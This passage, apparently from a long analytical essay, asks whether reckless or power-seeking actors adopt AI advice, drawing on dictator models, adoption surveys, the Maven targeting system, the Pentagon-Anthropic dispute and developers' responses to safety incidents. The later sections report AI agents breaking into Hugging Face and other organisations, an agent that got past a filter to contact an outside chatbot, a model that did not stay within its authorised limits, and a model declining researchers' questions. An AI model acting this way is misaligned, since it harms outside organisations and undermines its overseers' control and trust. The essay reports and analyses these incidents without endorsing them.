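| 80% | 63% | −0.5 | Stays loyal |
| 90% | 79% | +1.9 | Joins |

This dictator can safely employ the 80% vizier but not the 90% one. If he becomes weaker, so that half of all plots are strong, the 80% vizier will also betray him, because a plot that looks strong will now succeed 80% of the time.

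Dictators cannot easily solve the problem by promising viziers rewards or threatening them with punishment, because no court would make a dictator keep a promise and a fallen dictator cannot punish anyone.

Daniel Mattingly tested a related idea in *How the Party Commands the Gun* (2024), using records of more than 10,000 appointments in the Chinese military. Leaders favoured officers with personal ties to them when threats at home were greater, and gave more weight to competence when foreign threats were greater. This fits the model, though the study covers officers, not advisers. Personal ties are also an imperfect sign of loyalty, since a leader may promote people he knows because he can judge their ability better.

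Leong expects irresponsible actors to be poorly advised, and the model provides a firmer basis for this than simple foolishness. The dictator in the model is shrewd and wants the truth, but it is too dangerous for him to keep an adviser who is good at finding it. He is a power-seeking actor, like the general planning a coup, and may be no more reckless than a democratic leader. Elected leaders face less of this trade-off because an adviser who turns against them cannot normally seize power.

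An AI adviser could weaken this constraint. Because it would not seek office and could not flee to a rival, a dictator could get competent advice without employing a competent vizier. He would still have to trust whoever built and maintained it, which would be difficult if that was a foreign company. And if his subordinates had the same tool, it could turn an 80% vizier into a 90% one. A dictator who understood this would keep the best system for himself and give his officials a worse one or none. He would then no longer have to give up good advice to get loyal officials. Power-seekers could therefore gain more from AI advisers than would leaders who already had candid experts.

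### Cases that people remember because they ended badly

Historians study SIGMA and the assessments of post-war Iraq partly because the wars went badly. The Gulf War of 1991 was a quick American victory, so the warnings before it are much less famous. Admiral William Crowe, a recent chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, urged the Senate to give sanctions more time, and some analysts expected thousands of American deaths. President George H. W. Bush went to war anyway, and about 150 Americans died in battle. If the war had lasted for years, Crowe's testimony would probably be a standard example of unheeded advice.

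It can also be hard to show that leaders benefited from heeding a warning. In 1954, President Eisenhower considered intervening to save French forces at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. General Matthew Ridgway, the head of the Army, warned that a ground war would be very costly, and Eisenhower stayed out. Because that war was never fought, nobody can show that Ridgway's advice prevented a disaster. Eisenhower had other reasons to stay out, including the reluctance of Congress and Britain.

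Memory also distorts the record. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth (1975) asked students to estimate the probabilities of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow, then asked them after the visits to recall their estimates. The students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. An official who recalls knowing that an invasion would fail may be making the same error. Documents written before the event are therefore much better evidence than interviews or memoirs, including Zinni's recollection of his call and Pillar's account of what the administration wanted.

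Even readers who have the original documents can pick out only the predictions that came true. Several Republican senators made this objection to the committee's 2007 report, because the assessments of post-war Iraq had contained many other judgements. In 2016, however, the British inquiry into the war, led by John Chilcot, concluded that hindsight was not needed to see the risks of internal conflict, Iranian interference and al-Qaeda activity, because officials had explicitly identified them before the invasion. This rebuts the claim that nobody could have known, but it doesn't show how often officials identify equally grave risks that never materialise.

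A fairer test would include every forecast, whether or not anything memorable followed. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) did this for accuracy, scoring more than 1,500 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. They found the analysts generally accurate and, if anything, underconfident, a much better record than the famous failures alone would suggest.

Nobody has kept a comparable record of whether officials heed forecasts. RAND's archive contains 298 scored questions and how the crowd's estimate changed on each, but accuracy scores cannot show what an official did after seeing a forecast. Turan and colleagues propose a process for reviewing how forecasts influenced decisions and how those decisions turned out. If agencies began this record when each forecast arrived, before anyone knew which leaders would look reckless, researchers could compare leaders who had received equally bad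 news.

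## Who has taken up AI tools, and what they do with unwelcome findings

Nobody has kept such a record for AI advice either. But surveys now measure how many organisations use AI tools, and AI developers have disclosed some of what they did when their own models behaved dangerously.

### Firms

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of American businesses whether they have recently used AI. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026. Most of the rise came after early May, since the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a range of 17% to 20% from December until then. Figures from before November 2025 aren't comparable, because the Bureau used to ask only about AI used in producing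 goods or services and now asks about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Other surveys give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), put the share at nearly nine in ten. Part of the gap comes from how surveys count small firms. The Census figure gives a shop with two employees the same weight as a multinational, and large firms use AI more. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) charted the October data by firm size and showed that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used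 AI last winter, but that those firms accounted for 32% of employment.

Most of this use is probably shallow. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. In McKinsey's survey, half of the people who used AI at work said it helped them make better decisions. Their belief is weak evidence that their decisions improved, because the executives who consulted ChatGPT about Nvidia's share price became more confident while their predictions got worse.

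Small businesses seem to be moving towards using AI for decisions. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 alumni of its small-business training programme. Among those using AI, the share that used it for financial analysis and business planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026. About 74% of the AI users had no formal policy on how employees could use it. The planning category presumably includes both deliberative uses, such as asking a chatbot whether to open a second shop, and other uses, such as asking it to write the loan application for a shop already chosen.

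These surveys sort firms by characteristics such as size, age and industry, which are poor measures of caution. Yotzov and colleagues found more AI use at younger firms, which may take more risks but also have fewer old systems to replace. No large survey seems to cover both how much risk firms would impose on other people and what they use AI for. Researchers could start with banks, scoring their risk controls as Ellul and Yerramilli did and then comparing how banks with strong and weak controls use AI.

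### Whether rules slow down cautious organisations

An organisation that worries about harm may spend months testing a tool, checking its legal position and training staff. If so, reckless organisations would adopt the tools first.

The business figures give only limited support to this idea. Health care is heavily regulated, and a doctor who relies on bad advice can be sued. Yet 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI in the latest survey on Kent Applied's chart, three percentage points above the rate for all businesses. Large firms usually have more lawyers and compliance staff than small ones, and they also use AI more. But the survey counts a clinic that uses AI to write up appointments the same as one that uses it to choose treatments. Liability would mostly discourage the second use, which the overall rate doesn't measure separately.

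Rules seem to matter more in government. In a Forethought report, *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) argued that the American federal government was falling behind the private sector in adopting AI, which could leave it unable to respond to dangers from advanced AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that adoption had sped up but that a handful of large agencies still accounted for most of it. Three administrations in a row had made adoption a priority, so lack of interest at the top is not the main obstacle.

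The Government Accountability Office (2025) counted 1,110 uses of AI at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 571 the year before. Officials told the auditors they had trouble complying with existing federal policies and getting enough money and technical resources.

A slow approval process is a bigger disadvantage when the product changes quickly. Suppose an agency takes 18 months to approve an AI forecaster and developers release a better one every six months. The agency's staff will then get a version that is three releases behind. A company that needs no approval will have the newest one, even if the agency wanted it more.

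An agency that approves nothing for 18 months also benefits by avoiding the early versions, which may flatter users or give poor advice, but only if somebody uses the time to test the tool. A slow process isn't always careful: JPMorgan's reviewers approved a risk model that ran on error-filled spreadsheets. An agency that puts off adoption for years may also end up buying in a hurry after a crisis, with little time to test.

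An agency that is slow to adopt AI tools isn't necessarily cautious. Procurement rules exist largely to prevent favouritism, waste and security breaches, so an official can apply them without asking whether a project will hurt anyone. The rules can delay a prudent regulator as much as a careless one, while the companies these agencies regulate move ahead.

### Armed forces

The American armed forces have adopted one AI system, Maven, very widely despite their own procurement rules. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a platform, built mainly by the software company Palantir, that combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map. AI models mark possible targets. A user can select one, see a ranked list of the aircraft or weapons that could strike it, order the strike and watch the result.

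Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir, which sells the system, claims that the number has doubled every six months, from which CSIS infers about 80,000 a year later. This estimate depends on the seller's claim, but other evidence also points to rapid growth. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Pentagon had raised the contract's ceiling by $795m because it expected many more users. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every regional command now uses the system.

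Maven arguably aids judgement by saving analysts time. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, said that before such technology, analysts spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. The system can also show where civilians are, which could lead a commander to call off a strike. Its language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible plans, as the forecasting and scenario tools in Forethought's sketches would.

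Most of what is publicly known about the results concerns speed. The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before. In an exercise, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These figures show how quickly a military can carry out a decision to strike, but not how many targets were correct or whether the system ever led anyone to reconsider an operation.

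An operation that needs 20 people instead of 2,000 also has far fewer participants who might object, resign or tell a journalist. Drescher expected staffing problems to hinder people with bad aims, but a general planning a coup could avoid much of that problem if he controlled a system like this.

Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI for Military Decision-Making* that commanders need to balance their enthusiasm for AI decision aids with an understanding of the tools' limits. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, also from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. According to CSET's summary of the study, some were for systems that would use public data to inform strategic decisions, and others were for help with tactical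 decisions such as choosing targets.

Strategic systems could help with deliberation, such as judging how another country would respond to a blockade. The requests show only that the Chinese military wants this kind of advice. It may receive a poor tool or ignore what the tool predicts. Still, the requests are hard to reconcile with Leong's view that irresponsible actors have little interest in good judgement, unless he would consider the Chinese military responsible. The dictator in Egorov and Sonin's model would have a particular reason to buy such systems, because he can't safely employ a very competent adviser.

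CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* analyses writing by Chinese military experts, many of whom have misgivings about using AI systems that aren't trustworthy enough. An army can be careful about its tools because unreliable ones could make it lose.

### Facial recognition after protests

Local governments in China have also bought AI to control people. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of protests with government contracts for facial recognition. They found that local governments bought more of the technology after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later unrest.

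A correlation between protests and camera purchases could mislead, because a fast-growing city may have both more protests and more money for cameras. The researchers therefore used changes in the weather, which affect whether people go out to protest but have little to do with what the police would otherwise buy. This gives stronger evidence that unrest caused the purchases.

The companies that won these contracts went on to develop more software for both government and commercial customers. Buying AI for control therefore helped produce more AI and gave the suppliers experience that a company selling only to cautious customers would not have had.

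Facial recognition helps the police find a protester, but it doesn't show a mayor whether people have good reason to protest. The study is good evidence that a power-seeking actor will adopt AI quickly when it serves an existing aim. It doesn't show whether the same officials would reject a forecast that repression would fail, and they might want that forecast very much.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

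In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, fell out with Anthropic over how it could use the company's AI model, Claude. Claude provided the language tools in Maven. During renegotiation of a July 2025 contract, the Department asked for the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, and its chief executive explained why in Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*.

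| | Department of Defense | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance of Americans | No contractual limit beyond the law | Exclude it, because the law has not kept up with AI |
| Fully autonomous weapons | No contractual limit beyond the law | Exclude them, because current AI isn't reliable enough |
| Other lawful uses | Allow | Allow |
| Who should make operational decisions | The military | The military |

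Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied that the department wanted to use Claude for the two excluded purposes. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, he said it would not let any company dictate "the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". Anthropic replied that it had never sought a role in such decisions and that its exceptions concerned broad areas of use. The dispute was therefore partly about who should set the limits, and even a government with no plan to cross them could reasonably object to a private company setting them.

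The Department threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and use the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop the exceptions. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and on 3 March the Department designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. Meanwhile, the Department used Claude through Maven in the war in Iran, according to press reports cited by CSIS.

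The courts then disagreed, mainly because the two laws define the risk differently. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation in August as unlawful retaliation. She pointed out that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic afterward, which did not fit a real fear of sabotage. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the second law covers risks from any person, so the government did not have to show hostile intent. The appeals court also concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the designation.

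According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court relied partly on two incidents. In one, Claude declined to answer questions from researchers at a government agency. In the other, Anthropic objected that a possible operation would break its terms. The Department of War feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals.

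The case is not over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

The dispute was about permission to use a tool, so it is poor evidence about how the Pentagon responds to advice. It does include one unwelcome finding, Anthropic's warning that its product wasn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Amodei says the Department did not accept an offer to work together on reliability. But the Department may have agreed with the warning and still wanted to make the decision itself, as a hospital might accept a drug maker's warning but object to a contract that banned doctors from using the drug.

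The case also affects which tools will be available. An AI system's refusal can protect outsiders, as human agents' refusals did in Köbis and colleagues' experiments, but a customer may see it as a defect. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide models for classified networks, and their agreements may also have limits. But if large customers consistently prefer suppliers with fewer limits, those suppliers will grow faster, and other buyers will more easily get a tool that never refuses.

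### Developers as the first users

AI developers race one another, and they can use a new model for months before anyone else. They also use AI much more deeply than most firms. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the exact figures deserve some doubt. It had already said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May.

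For comparison, the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an hour and a half a week. The figures measure different things, but the gap is large enough to show that racing actors can be the heaviest users. This is partly because they make the tool, know how to use it and employ people who write code all day. They also use it because a developer that automates its research before its rivals do can pull ahead.

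Most of this looks like tactical use, in which people decide what to build and AI helps them build it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated research intern that carries out well-defined tasks, and added that "people still set our research priorities". Some of the work may be safety research, which could protect outsiders even if nobody asked the AI whether to go ahead.

Developers can reasonably keep the decision with people, and few critics of AI companies want a model to make it. But a developer could still ask an AI system for a forecast, such as how likely its next model is to escape the developer's controls. No developer seems to have published such a forecast along with an account of how the developer responded.

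### What developers did after bad safety findings

Developers have published how they responded to test results and incidents, which are unwelcome findings but not advice from an AI. A company that responds to a break-in by its own agents has already seen the damage, and might be much less willing to act on a model's prediction of one.

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September it gave its new model, GPT-6 Astra, the highest risk rating for cyberattacks, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers.

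The bad news therefore delayed OpenAI's work and led the company to keep the most dangerous abilities out of the public version, but OpenAI still released the product. Whether OpenAI heeded the bad news depends on how good the safeguards are. If they work, OpenAI reduced the danger without giving up the product, much as Google's executives filled a vacancy by changing their plans after employees bet against them.

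After further incidents, OpenAI said in September that it would pause all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. The Press Trust of India instead reported that the trigger was an agent in training that got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

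This pause restricted OpenAI more than keeping a model from the public would have, because it also limited what the company's own staff could do. A developer that only delays a release can still use the model to build the next one, so it alone benefits while customers and rivals wait.

Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. This is the clearest case of a developer giving up a plan because of a test result, but OpenAI's motive is less clear. A model that exceeds its authority could delete a customer's files or break into another company's systems, so OpenAI had good commercial reasons to hold it back even if it was not concerned about harm to others.

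Publicity and law probably also mattered. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept it quiet. Reuters later reported that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies, including OpenAI. Competition gave OpenAI a reason not to delay, because each week of delay gave rivals time to catch up. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each factor contributed.

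The known cases are also a biased sample. Famous historical disasters over-represent warnings that leaders ignored, while the public mostly hears about AI developers' findings when the company acted on them and then announced them. If a company saw a bad test result, released the model anyway and nothing happened, it may not have disclosed the result.

Anthropic changed how it would respond to future bad findings in a new version of its safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It had previously promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

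A serious argument for the change is that if one company stops and its rivals continue, the technology may arrive almost as soon, from developers who took less care. In *Racing to Ruin*, too, firms facing a high risk want to stop only if their rivals do.

But a rule that depends on having a lead is weakest in a close race. Suppose three companies are level, and each will pause only when it is clearly ahead. None is, so none pauses, even if all three believe the test results are alarming. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, close races are also the ones in which the leader takes the least care.

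Anthropic has paused some work since then, although it had made no general promise to do so. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended riskier training environments for several weeks. These pauses were limited, and a much smaller sacrifice than stopping development while a rival continued.

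Anthropic loosened a limit on itself in February, and two days later it refused the Pentagon's terms, risking a government contract to keep limits on a customer. Whether the company counts as cautious or reckless therefore depends on which decision is considered. The competitive pressure also differed, since pausing alone would have let rivals overtake Anthropic in building the technology, while refusing one customer mainly meant losing revenue and influence.

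Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since asked for the kind of agreement that would reduce the disadvantage of pausing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace and that governments cooperate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to control its pace and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. If Meta decides alone when to pause, a rival that will pause only when it has a clear lead still has to consider how close Meta is.
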